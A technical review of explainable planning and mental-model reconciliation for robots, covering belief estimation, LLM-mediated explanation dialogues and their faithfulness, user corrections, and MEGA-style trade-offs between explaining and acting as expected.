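Outside a laboratory, people and robots may well not share a vocabulary. A commander may talk about "the passage by the stairs" when the robot's model has only numbered locations. The vocabularies may also cover different things. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that people may not know that an object or action is unknown to the robot. They would then have no reason to ask about it.

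The honesty rules prevent the robot from telling white lies like the one about the blocked door. They also require honesty from the person, which a designer can't enforce. Someone who says "I agree" just to get back to work will end Dung and Son's dialogue with M_H uncorrected, and the robot will count it as a success. People can also be honestly mistaken about their own beliefs. Dennis and Oren assume that both parties apply the agent's rules correctly, and they name forgetful or careless participants as an important subject for later work.

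None of the three protocols changes the robot's model, even when the person has found a mistake in it. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can correct either the robot's model or the person's.

### Estimating beliefs from the dialogue

A robot should learn more about a person as they talk, and one way to find out what the person believes is to ask. Dung and Son describe a 2020 method by Grover, Smith and Kambhampati in which the robot shows the person a starting situation, a goal and a plan, and learns about M_H from yes-or-no answers.

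Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, instead estimate the person's beliefs from the arguments in a dialogue. Their method, Persona, assigns a probability P(m) to each possible set of beliefs m, and all sets start out equally likely. When either party presents an argument A, the person's confidence in it gives a probability p. Let P(A) be the total probability of the sets that fit the argument. The new probability of each set is then

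p · P(m) / P(A) if m fits the argument, and

(1 − p) · P(m) / (1 − P(A)) if it doesn't.

Suppose there are eight possible sets of beliefs, and two of them fit the robot's argument. If p is 0.67, those two share a probability of 0.67, and the other six share 0.33. The person then makes a counterargument that fits two of those six, with a p of 0.9. These two now share 0.9, and the two that fitted the robot's argument drop to about 0.04 each.

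An earlier version, *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), assumed that people state their confidence accurately. Persona drops this assumption because of prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which holds that people overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Persona fits a curve to each person and uses it to convert their stated confidence into a probability. In the example, the curve converted the person's stated confidence in the robot's argument from 0.6 to 0.67.

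To test Persona, Tang and colleagues had people argue with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. They analysed data from 184 participants. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict the next ranking, and did so significantly better than two older methods in all four rounds tested.

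The personal curve contributed less than the basic update rule. Without the curve, predictions were significantly worse in three of the four rounds, though two of those results were barely significant. The curve made no significant difference to predictions of how strongly people believed each argument.

Persona doesn't yet give a robot the M_H it needs for planning. Participants had to rate and rank their beliefs every round, which few people would tolerate in an ordinary conversation. They also chose from only four views, while a domain with 20 independent facts has over a million possible combinations. Tang and colleagues leave the application to planning for later work.

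Persona also estimates what people believe about the subject, whereas M_H is what they believe about the robot's model. A commander may understand that the robot thinks the corridor is blocked and still have little confidence that the robot is right. The robot could tell from the low rating that the commander disagrees, but not whether they had understood.

Both Persona and dialectical reconciliation work with logical formulas, so what people say has to be translated into formulas first. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose combining formal argumentation with large language models, which handle ordinary text well but whose reasoning is hard to check.

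## Explanation dialogues carried out by language models

Few people would phrase an objection to a robot as logical premises, and a menu limits them to the questions its designer thought of. Large language models can avoid both problems. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate what the person types and phrase the replies, while conventional algorithms find the plans and compute the explanations.

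### Goals that no plan can combine

The system is for people who have more goals than any plan can achieve. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to their sports match. The cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so the parent can't do both.

A *minimal conflict* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists as soon as the person gives up any one of them. A *minimal correction* is a set of goals that the person can give up to make all the others achievable, and it contains no goal that they could have kept. The parent has one minimal conflict, {cooking, match}, and two minimal corrections, {cooking} and {match}. Adding shopping to any of these sets would stop it from being minimal. (The paper misprints the conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}, which would mean that the parent could do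 neither.)

Every correction must include at least one goal from every conflict, or that conflict would remain. A program that has found all the minimal conflicts can therefore work out the minimal corrections without further planning. Finding the conflicts is the hard part because the program must establish which sets of goals no plan can achieve together, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

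### From the parent's words to the reply

Suppose the current plan includes the shopping and the match, and the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system answers in three steps:

1. A language model classifies the question as "How can this goal be satisfied?" and matches "cook dinner" to the cooking goal. The chat window shows the parent how the system has understood the question.
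2. The formal explainer looks for minimal corrections that keep the cooking. The only one is {match}. The explainer would then remove any goals that the current plan already leaves out, but here there are none, so it returns {match}.
3. Another language model phrases the result: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The parent can then choose a new selection of goals, and the planner looks for a plan that achieves them.

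The explainer handles six types of question, which the researchers collected by interviewing future users at a manufacturing company. If no plan can achieve the selected goals, the user can ask why, or how to change the selection so that one can. If a plan leaves out a goal, the user can ask why, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether it is possible, and how to achieve it. All six types are about goals, unlike Krarup and colleagues' questions, which were about actions and their order.

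When a user asks a "whether" question, the explainer assumes that they want to keep everything the current plan achieves, because human planners answered such questions that way. If the parent asks whether they can cook dinner, the standard reply is "It is not possible", although it would be possible without the match. The language model that phrases the reply also receives the corrections, so it can mention this option, but it doesn't have to.

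A third language model suggests up to three questions, which appear as buttons. The researchers added it after people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. A fourth turns new wishes, such as "never bring kids shopping", into logical formulas for the planner. All four are GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different instructions.

If the user asks a follow-up question about an earlier answer, it goes straight to the language model that phrases replies. That model may then also have to reason about the conflicts and corrections it already has. One example in its instructions lists five conflicts, and the user asks which would remain if the parent didn't cook lunch. The model has to check each conflict itself to answer. It is instructed to use only the conflicts and corrections supplied, but no program checks that it has done so or that its reasoning is right.

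### What 131 people did with it

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on a harder version of the parent's problem, with 19 activities for a parent and two children. These activities had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each activity was worth one to three points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the selection with the most points, for a bonus of up to £5. The best selection drops six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, even though it is worth three points. The system had no information about the points, so it could identify which activities conflicted but not which to drop.

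One group used the language models. The other chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from simple templates.

| Average per person | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Minutes spent | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best selection. The language-model group seemed to reach good scores after fewer rounds of planning, but that difference wasn't significant either, and it didn't appear when the researchers compared scores over time.

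The language-model group asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4, but a single question could lead to several requests to the explainer. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals?" makes the explainer check every remaining goal. The group's questions led to an average of 41.7 requests, so participants got more computed information with less effort. That may be why they rated the explanations significantly higher for improving their plans and making the task easier.

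In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the conversational explanations benefit people who use them a lot, but people who wanted the bonus more may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

Most exchanges were short. The median conversation had two turns, a question and an answer, although the average was 4.3 because some went on much longer. Users picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions. (The paper bases this figure on 1,679 questions, more than twice what 66 people asking 11.4 each would produce, so the count may include a practice task.)

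The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. In some failures, it asked for clarification it didn't need, which is only a nuisance. In others, it treated a new question as a follow-up, so it replied without running the computation the question required. The 91% may overstate the system's accuracy. If the sample had the usual share of suggested questions, a language model wrote most of them, and questions that people phrase themselves are probably harder to translate.

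Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies matched the explainer's results. They say that it is hard to judge the correctness of a summary and leave this out of the paper's scope. The scores offer some reassurance, since badly wrong replies would probably have held the group back, but occasional errors could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also left other parts of the system untested:

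- The researchers switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone would have the same task.
- They computed all the conflicts in advance, so nobody had to wait for an answer.
- Participants saw which goals a plan achieved but never saw the plan.

Every group received explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining goal conflicts works better than giving no explanation. That study used templates, so it doesn't show whether a language model's replies are accurate.

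### Whether the wording matches the result

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the result, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. The distinction matters here because people preferred the language model's replies to the template answers, which contained only what the explainer had computed.

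In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, faithfulness should be relatively easy to check because the correct answer is a set of goals that the computer has already stored. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) shows how to run such a check on explanations of certificates, which are machine-checkable proofs that a process has or lacks some property, such as being able to reach a certain state. One language model explains a certificate in English. A second model sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the certificate, and a conventional program compares the result with the original. The explanation passes if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts.

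Rodriguez and colleagues tried 16 pairings of four commercial language models, with one model to explain each certificate and one to rebuild it, on 420 certificates from financial compliance. The best pairing passed 76.1% of the time. The models misspelt names, left items out of long lists and assigned facts to the wrong part of the proof. The rebuilding model may have caused some of the failures, so the failure rate may overstate how many explanations were wrong.

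The researchers' own much smaller network passed 90.0% of the time, but for many certificates it produced 37 versions and the checking program helped choose among them. The language models had one attempt each. With one version per certificate, the network passed only 61.7% of the time. Checking several drafts against the formal result therefore seems to matter more than which model writes them.

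A similar test would work for goal conflicts. A second language model could extract the goals the user has to give up from "You'd need to cancel the sports match", and a program could compare the result with {match}. A summary that left out some conflicts would still pass, because the test only detects wrong facts. The method also can't check vaguer statements, such as that most of the trouble comes from the afternoon, because they don't correspond to a particular set of goals.

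A language model given the right information won't necessarily use it. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gave six models 90 programming questions that three textbooks could answer. Even when the models received passages retrieved from the textbooks, the median share of an answer traceable to the books was only 22% to 40%, depending on the model. The rest wasn't necessarily false, and a short list of conflicts is easier to follow than a textbook. Still, these figures are a reason to test a model's replies rather than rely on its instructions.

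Studies of robots that explain themselves through language models have mostly not measured whether the explanations close the gap between expected and actual behaviour. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm helps a person inspect cases for computer drives. The robot stores facts about each run of the task in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions, and uses them to compare two runs, for example by which was faster or needed more human help. A language model then rewrites the comparison. Across 153 comparisons, the rewriting cut the most detailed texts from an average of 1,789 words to 132.

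Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues report that the short versions preserve the meaning, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.87. However, they calculated these scores by counting the words that the two texts share, ignoring their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score a perfect 1. The measure therefore can't detect a reversed comparison, which is the mistake that matters most here, and nobody read the explanations to check them.

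Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a robot guide dog that comments on its movements. Twelve people followed it along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model generated the comments from a list of nearby obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the robot's planned route. The version that used both the list and the route and spoke every three seconds generally got the highest ratings for trust and satisfaction. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more.

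These ratings don't show whether the comments were accurate, and people who can't see the hallway can't easily judge that. In the version without the route, one of the paper's sample comments ends "Continue forward safely." The model's input covered only the obstacles that the robot had detected, which isn't enough to establish that the path was safe. Two of the three sample comments also exceed the eight-word limit in the model's instructions, another small sign that instructions alone don't guarantee compliance.

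### Letting the person correct the robot

The systems above mainly give the person information about the robot's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Britt Besch and colleagues, describes a robot that also accepts corrections. It is a wheelchair with a robotic arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a mug.

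The robot has a database of the kinds of object it knows, a record of the objects it has currently located, and a list of actions with their preconditions. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object in the question. It then works through four checks to find where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's.

| Check | Example of a question | Explanation |
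|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the robot know this kind of object? | Why can't you grasp the pineapple? | It doesn't know pineapples |
| 2. Can it do the action now? | Why can't you grasp the apple? | It can, so there is no difference to explain |
| 3. Has it located the object? | Why can't you grasp the purple mug? | It hasn't located a purple mug |
| 4. Is a precondition missing? | Why can't you pour into the green mug? | It isn't holding a bottle to pour from |

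If the robot knows the object and has located it, and no precondition is missing, the system concludes that the robot has never learned the action. For example, when a user asks the robot to cut an apple, the system answers that the robot has never learned to cut.

The robot starts without an estimate of M_H and uses each question to infer one difference between M_H and its own model. For example, someone who asks why it can't grasp the purple mug presumably believes that the robot has located one. The language model helps here by recognising that "greenish cup" probably refers to the object the robot calls "green_mug", whereas Dung and Son's protocol needed both sides to use the same terms.

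The explanation may reveal that the robot is mistaken, rather than the user. If the robot says that it can't put a cup in the microwave because the door is closed, and the user replies, "But the microwave is open!", the system changes the robot's record of the door, and the action becomes available. If the robot has overlooked an object, a model that can interpret images searches the camera view for it and suggests moving the wheelchair to see better. If that fails, the system adds the object to the robot's record, and the user steers the arm towards it to show where it is.

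These corrections can change M_R, which the methods in earlier sections couldn't do. For example, the commander could tell the rescue robot that the supposed rubble is only smoke. However, the system accepts what the user says about a precondition without checking it. If the user says the microwave is open when it's closed, the robot gains a false belief. This risk is smaller when the user is steering the arm and can see the door than when a commander is outside the building with an old map. Users also can't teach the robot new kinds of objects or new actions, which usually takes an expert.

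The researchers tried the system on the real robot themselves, without the step that searches the camera view and suggests moving the wheelchair. They then tested parts of the system, including that step, in simulation on 40 cases, running each three times.

| What they tested | Cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining a missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
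| Suggesting how to recover when an object is missing | 16 | 78.1% |

A model that saw only the camera image and general instructions did much worse on all three, so the robot's records were essential. Many of the mistakes with preconditions came from odd names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy from 78.8% to 92.4%. The researchers found the problem in the same 11 cases they used to test the dictionary, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

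One of the researchers and a language model each judged the answers, and the percentages are averages of their judgments. The two agreed closely, but the same model had written the answers, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The simulations didn't include corrections to preconditions, and no users took part. The system explains only single actions, and explaining why a whole plan is the best one remains future work.

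A similar proposal, *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, lets the robot start the conversation when the person does something it didn't expect. A language model decides whose mental model lacks a fact, and the robot states that fact using a template, which avoids the risk of unfaithful wording. The person then repeats it in their own words, so the robot can notice a misunderstanding that a simple "I agree" would hide. The paper describes a planned study in which people organise a dinner party with a robot, but reports no results yet.

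### When the language model can plan

Fouilhé and colleagues leave planning to conventional algorithms, arguing that language models can't do complex planning reliably despite recent progress. One of the two experimental studies they cite is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). As its title suggests, the study is weak support for that claim, and a revised version with newer models strengthens the case against the claim.

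Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 new problems from eight standard planning domains. A separate program checked every plan. In a second test, they replaced all the names with random strings, so the models couldn't use the meanings of words such as "truck" and "drive".

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
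| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The general claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. It may still be true of GPT-4.1-mini, the small model in Fouilhé and colleagues' system, since even the larger GPT-4.1 solved so few of the problems. Performance also depends on the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the best conventional planner solved 23. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and the conventional planner solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power than the conventional planners.

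Solving these problems is not enough for explanation, because any valid plan counted as a solution, whereas model reconciliation needs the cost of an optimal plan. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding optimal plans.

Goal conflicts pose an even greater difficulty. Cooking and the match conflict if no plan achieves both. If a language model finds a plan that does, a program can easily check it. But the model's failure to find one, like that of Krarup and colleagues' planner, doesn't prove that none exists. Establishing a conflict takes an algorithm that can prove this, which is a reason to keep a formal explainer in Fouilhé and colleagues' system even if language models become the better planners.

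This combination would work as long as someone has written down M_R. The checking program would confirm that the language model's plan is valid, and the explainer could compute the conflicts without knowing how the model found the plan. Mahesar and Parsons's arguments would still apply, because they depend only on the plan and M_R.

If a language model controls the robot without a written M_R, there is no formal result to compare with its explanations. A faithful explanation then has to reflect what happened inside the language model. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and different tests may capture different aspects of it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, finds that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful.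 These explanations can also change with the wording of the request.

A good reason for a step can differ from the reason a model took it. In Corrêa and colleagues' work, Gemini 3.1 Pro often rearranges stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from scratch. If someone asked why it had moved a particular block, it could truthfully answer that the block was on top of one it needed. That answer would justify the step but not describe how the model chose it, because under this strategy the model would have moved the block anyway.

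The justification may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the plan is sound, but someone who wants to anticipate the robot's next plan needs the actual strategy. If they believe the robot moves only the blocks in its way, they will be surprised when it takes apart a stack that was already correct. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test for this. Participants see a question and a language model's answer, and predict how the model will answer a related question. They then read the model's explanation and predict again. A similar test for a robot would show people one plan with its explanation and ask them what the robot will do next.

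## Choosing between explaining and behaving as expected

Explicable planning looks for a plan that fits the person's existing mental model, while model reconciliation keeps the robot's optimal plan and looks for updates to the mental model that justify it. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm, MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), returns a *balanced plan*, a plan and an explanation chosen together by trading off the length of the explanation against how far the plan departs from the robot's optimum.

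### What MEGA minimises

MEGA considers a plan π and a set of updates E only if π works in M_R and is optimal in M_H + E. Once the person has heard the explanation, they should therefore see no cheaper alternative. Among these pairs, MEGA picks the one that minimises

|E| + α · (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)).

Here |E| is the number of updates, and the bracket is the extra cost the robot accepts compared with its best plan. The weight α sets how many updates one unit of extra cost is worth. With α at 0.5, the robot will accept up to two units of extra cost to avoid one update. (The earlier formula for explicable planning used α for the weight of the person's surprise, so a high α made the robot conform. In MEGA, a high α makes it explain.)

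The number of updates is a proxy for both the person's effort in understanding the explanation and the robot's effort in sending it. The effort of sending matters for a rover on Mars or a robot with a poor radio link in a collapsed building.

When α is 0, only the length of the explanation counts, and MEGA returns the most explicable plan. Even this plan may need explanation, because the robot may be unable to carry out the plan the person expects. With Fetch, for example, no plan that works is optimal in the original M_H, so MEGA returns the four-step plan with one update, "moving needs a tucked arm", whatever the value of α.

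A designer would rarely want α to be exactly 0, because the formula then gives an efficient plan and a very inefficient one the same score if their explanations are the same length.

At the other end, Chakraborti and colleagues show that setting α to the total number of differences between the two models always gives a plan that is optimal for the robot. An explanation cannot contain more updates than there are differences, so one unit of extra plan cost weighs at least as much as any explanation. This assumes that the next-best plan costs at least one unit more than the best. A much lower α may be enough in practice. In their tests with a simulated Mars rover, MEGA was choosing the robot's optimal plan by the time α reached 1.

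MEGA can also shorten an explanation while keeping the robot's plan optimal. When the robot has several optimal plans, MEGA compares them and chooses the one that is easiest to explain.

Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, MEGA's search tries the shortest sets of updates first. For each resulting model, it finds the optimal plans, checks which of them work in M_R, and calculates the objective. It stops when it reaches a model with an optimal plan that is also optimal in M_R. Later models need explanations at least as long, and their plans can't be better in M_R, so none can improve the objective. The stopping point doesn't depend on α, so if the radio link gets worse halfway through a mission, the robot can lower α and choose again among the pairs of explanations and plans it has already found.

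### Clearing rubble or using a new opening

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated MEGA on a Fetch robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. The robot has to photograph something elsewhere in a damaged building. The commander outside expects it to take the passage between points p1 and p8, but rubble now blocks that passage. Two other routes are possible.

| Route | Extra work for the robot | What the robot has to explain |
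|---|---|---|
| The corridor between p2 and p3 | Clearing rubble out of the way | The passage from p1 to p8 is blocked |
| A new opening left by a collapsed wall | None | The passage from p1 to p8 is blocked, and the ways from p6 to p7 and from p7 to p5 are open |

If clearing the rubble adds d units of cost, the robot should clear it and explain one change when 1 + α · d is less than 3, which means when α is below 2/d. At higher values of α, it should use the opening and explain three changes. For a d of 10, the switch comes at α = 0.2.

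The robot has to mention the blocked passage whichever of the two routes it takes, because the commander would otherwise think the direct way was still open and better. The explicable planners described earlier could not give this explanation.

The commander who hears only about the blocked passage still doesn't know that the wall has collapsed. That knowledge has no value in MEGA because the method accounts only for the current task.

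### Where the balanced plan wins

Chakraborti and colleagues later used similar maps in their rescue game, which gives a rough comparison of the three kinds of plan. On average, the robot's optimal plans needed 2.5 updates and cost 5.5, the balanced plans needed 1 and cost 8.5, and the explicable plans needed none and cost 16. If 5.5 is the lowest possible cost, the objective has the following values.

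| Plan | Formula | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 + 3α | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Explicable | 10.5α | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The balanced plan is better than the robot's optimal plan when 1 + 3α < 2.5, which means α is below 0.5. The explicable plan is better than the balanced one when 10.5α < 1 + 3α, which means α is below about 0.13. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different maps (124 cases for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones).

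A robot that could only explain fully or conform fully would switch between the two at an α of about 0.24, where both come to 2.5. The balanced plan comes to about 1.7 there, because the first step towards expected behaviour saves one and a half updates for 3 units of extra cost, while saving the last update takes another 7.5 units.

A robot that makes the same trip ten times incurs the extra plan cost ten times but has to explain only once. The balanced plan would then beat the optimal one only if α were below 0.05.

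### How people responded to balanced plans

On six of the 12 maps in the rescue game, some of the 27 players saw a balanced or an explicable plan instead of the robot's optimal one. A balanced plan looks wrong until the robot explains it, so Chakraborti and colleagues expected players to ask about balanced and optimal plans equally often, and about explicable plans less often.

The results were as expected, but they rest on very few responses. The comparison uses the two maps that had both a balanced and an explicable plan. Those maps drew 54 responses, 13 of them to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. Players asked about balanced and optimal plans at similar rates, though with only 12 responses to balanced plans, the comparison could have missed even a large difference.

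Players still asked for an explanation of about four of the 13 explicable plans, so a robot that behaves as expected must still be ready for questions. They also failed to ask in 20–25% of the cases where the route looked worse than the best one on their map. The figure is about 40% in the group's other paper on the game, perhaps because that paper covers more maps.

The game couldn't show whether people benefit from the shorter explanations that come with balanced plans. It deducted 5 points per request however long the answer was, so players who saw a balanced plan had to ask just as often and lost just as many points. Outside the game, too, much of the burden of an explanation may come from the interruption. Suppose each explanation adds a fixed burden f, measured in updates, on top of its length. With the averages above, the explicable plan would then beat the balanced one whenever α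 was below (1 + f)/7.5. Once f reached 2.75, the balanced plan would never be the best choice.

Chakraborti and colleagues leave α to the designer but suggest that a robot could learn it for each person, since some players asked for explanations much more often than others. The number of requests wouldn't be enough to set α, because someone who asks often may enjoy explanations or fear the penalty for a wrong answer. Neither motive shows how much of the robot's time they would give up to avoid listening to an explanation.

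### How long the choice takes

MEGA must solve a new planning problem for each model it examines. The researchers also tested an approximate version, meant to save time, which computes only one optimal plan per model and discards the model if that plan fails in M_R. This version can miss solutions. For example, someone might believe that Fetch must lower its torso to move and that tucking lowers it. That person would consider two plans equally good, one with a tuck and one with a crouch. If the program computes the plan with the crouch, which fails in M_R, it discards the model even though the plan with the tuck works.

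The experiments covered three problems in each of two standard domains. In the first, a Martian watches a Mars rover but has outdated and overcautious ideas about how it works. In the second, onlookers watch a robot barman and don't know that it can mix drinks without a free hand.

| Differences between the models | Rover: updates | Rover: seconds | Barman: updates | Barman: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
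| 2 | 0–1 | 1–8 | 2 | 2–45 |
| 7 | 1–5 | 6–126 | 4–6 | 58–4,184 |
| 10 | 3–6 | 53–1,062 | 6 | 953–5,576 |

With ten differences, the slowest problem took over an hour and a half. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the robot spends this time before it acts, so a person who asks for an explanation doesn't have to wait for it. But the person still has to wait for the robot to start, and a rescue robot can't wait an hour before acting.

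### Explanations as steps in the plan

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treat each explanation as an action that the robot can carry out, with a cost like any other. An ordinary planner then decides what to do and what to say in a single search over plans rather than models. The researchers call the result a *self-explaining plan* because some of its steps help the person understand the rest.

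In the basic version, a solution is a plan and a set of true updates such that the plan works both in M_R and in the updated M_H. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding one is PSPACE-complete, as ordinary planning is. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The task is at least as hard as ordinary planning in general, because it is the same as ordinary planning when M_H and M_R are identical. It isn't fundamentally harder, because a program can translate it into an ordinary planning problem whose size grows in proportion to the original. Ordinary planning can already take extremely long in the worst case, so this task can too.

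The translation gives each fact a second copy, which records whether the person believes it. It also adds a switch for each statement that the robot could explain. In an example from the paper, the robot can drive from p1 to p2 only if the path is clear, but the person thinks it can drive over any debris. The new move action has four preconditions:

- The robot is at p1.
- The person believes that the robot is at p1.
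- The path from p1 to p2 is clear.
- If the switch "told that moving needs a clear path" is on, the person believes that the path is clear.

Moving changes the robot's location and the person's belief about that location. The explanatory action has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn the switch on. When the person believes in a precondition that doesn't exist, that precondition's switch starts on and the explanation turns it off instead.

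This example also shows why it isn't enough for a plan to work in both models. The person thinks every move is possible until the explanation, after which they rule out any move along a path they don't believe is clear. Telling someone about an additional precondition can never make a plan look more feasible, so a planner that checks only feasibility has no use for such an explanation. Fetch's four-step plan already works in M_H, for instance, so the basic version would let the robot carry it out without explaining anything.

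Sreedharan and colleagues therefore have the planner check whether the physical steps of each complete plan are optimal in the updated M_H, and reject the plan if they aren't. "Moving needs a tucked arm" is then worth saying because it rules out a plan the person would otherwise consider better. The test requires more planning for each candidate, and the theorem about valid solutions doesn't cover this test.

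The planner can place explanations anywhere in the plan. A designer can require any explanation of an action to come before the robot first performs that action. The person then doesn't have to revise what they thought of earlier steps, and the planner has fewer plans to search.

### Showing instead of telling

Ordinary actions can inform people too. In the translated problem, the designer includes a change in the person's beliefs among the effects of a physical action. If the commander thinks a door is locked and sees the robot open it, they learn that it was unlocked without being told. MEGA can't represent these effects on beliefs.

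In the paper's example, the robot has to get from P1 to P17 in a building. The commander expects it to use the passage from P16 to P17, which is blocked. The commander also wrongly believes that fire blocks the way from P2 to P3 and that the door at P8 is locked. Most actions have a cost of 10, but going through a door has a cost of 20 and clearing rubble has a cost of 50.

| Cost of each spoken update | Chosen route | What the robot explains | Cost of route | Total cost |
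|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From P2 to P3 | P2 to P3 is clear, and P16 to P17 is blocked | 80 | 82 |
| 100 | Through the door at P8 | P16 to P17 is blocked | 100 | 200 |

Choosing the door makes the route longer by 20, but opening it replaces one update. With these costs, the door is therefore the better choice when an update costs more than 20.

A robot can inform a person through its actions only when the person is watching. A commander who has to approve the plan beforehand would see a route through a door they believe is locked. Even a commander who is watching may wonder why the robot is heading for that door until it opens. The designer also has to predict what an observer will conclude from the robot's actions. Sreedharan and colleagues advise keeping these predictions simple, so that the robot doesn't rely on people to reason back through the whole plan.

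A designer who wants the robot to keep its own optimal plan can set a low penalty for explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues show that this works if the penalties for all possible explanations add up to no more than the gap between the robot's best plan and its next-best one. MEGA's upper value for α follows the same logic. Dividing MEGA's objective by α gives each update a penalty of 1/α, so with n differences and a gap of one unit, α has to be at least n.

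They compared their method with the approximate version of MEGA on 75 problems, 15 from each of five domains. The models differed by five random changes in Gripper and Driverlog, and by ten in the other three domains.

| Domain | Solved with explanatory actions | Solved by approximate MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 |

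The new method solved 39 problems and MEGA 22, but Elevator accounts for 14 of the 17 additional ones. In Blocksworld, where both solved the same number, the new method took about a quarter of the time on average. It still failed on almost half of the problems. (The paper gives the time limit as 30 minutes, but some of its average times are close to an hour, so the limit was probably longer.)

No people took part in this work. Sreedharan and colleagues cite earlier studies of the separate components, including the rescue game for balanced plans, but none of the studies they cite tested a plan that mixes spoken explanations with actions meant to inform.

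### Three costs in one formula

MEGA insists that the plan must look optimal once the person has heard the explanation. Sometimes a little remaining surprise is cheaper than the words needed to remove it. In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give a more general objective with three costs:

a · C(π, M_R) + b · C(E) + c · IE(π, M_H + E).

C(E) is the cost of communicating the updates, ideally for both the robot and the person. IE is the inexplicability score that remains after the explanation. The weights a, b and c set how much each cost matters.

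With Fetch, the plan costs 4 whether or not the robot explains it. If the robot says nothing, the plan differs from the expected one by one unit of cost, so the objective is 4a + c. If the robot explains that moving needs a tucked arm, the surprise disappears and the objective is 4a + b. The robot should therefore explain when one update adds less to the objective than one unit of surprise, which means when b is less than c.

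The approaches described so far are special cases of this formula:

- If the robot can't communicate, only the plan cost and the surprise remain, as in explicable planning.
- If the remaining surprise has to be zero, the formula gives MEGA's balanced plans, with α equal to a/b when C(E) is the number of updates.
- If the plan must also be optimal for the robot, what remains is to find the cheapest minimally complete explanation for any of its optimal plans.

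In the building with the door, replacing the strict requirement for optimality with a penalty led the robot to take the same route through the door without mentioning the blocked passage. This saved a message but left the commander thinking there was a better route. The penalty has to reflect what that misunderstanding could lead to, and a designer who considers only the commander's momentary puzzlement can easily set it too low.

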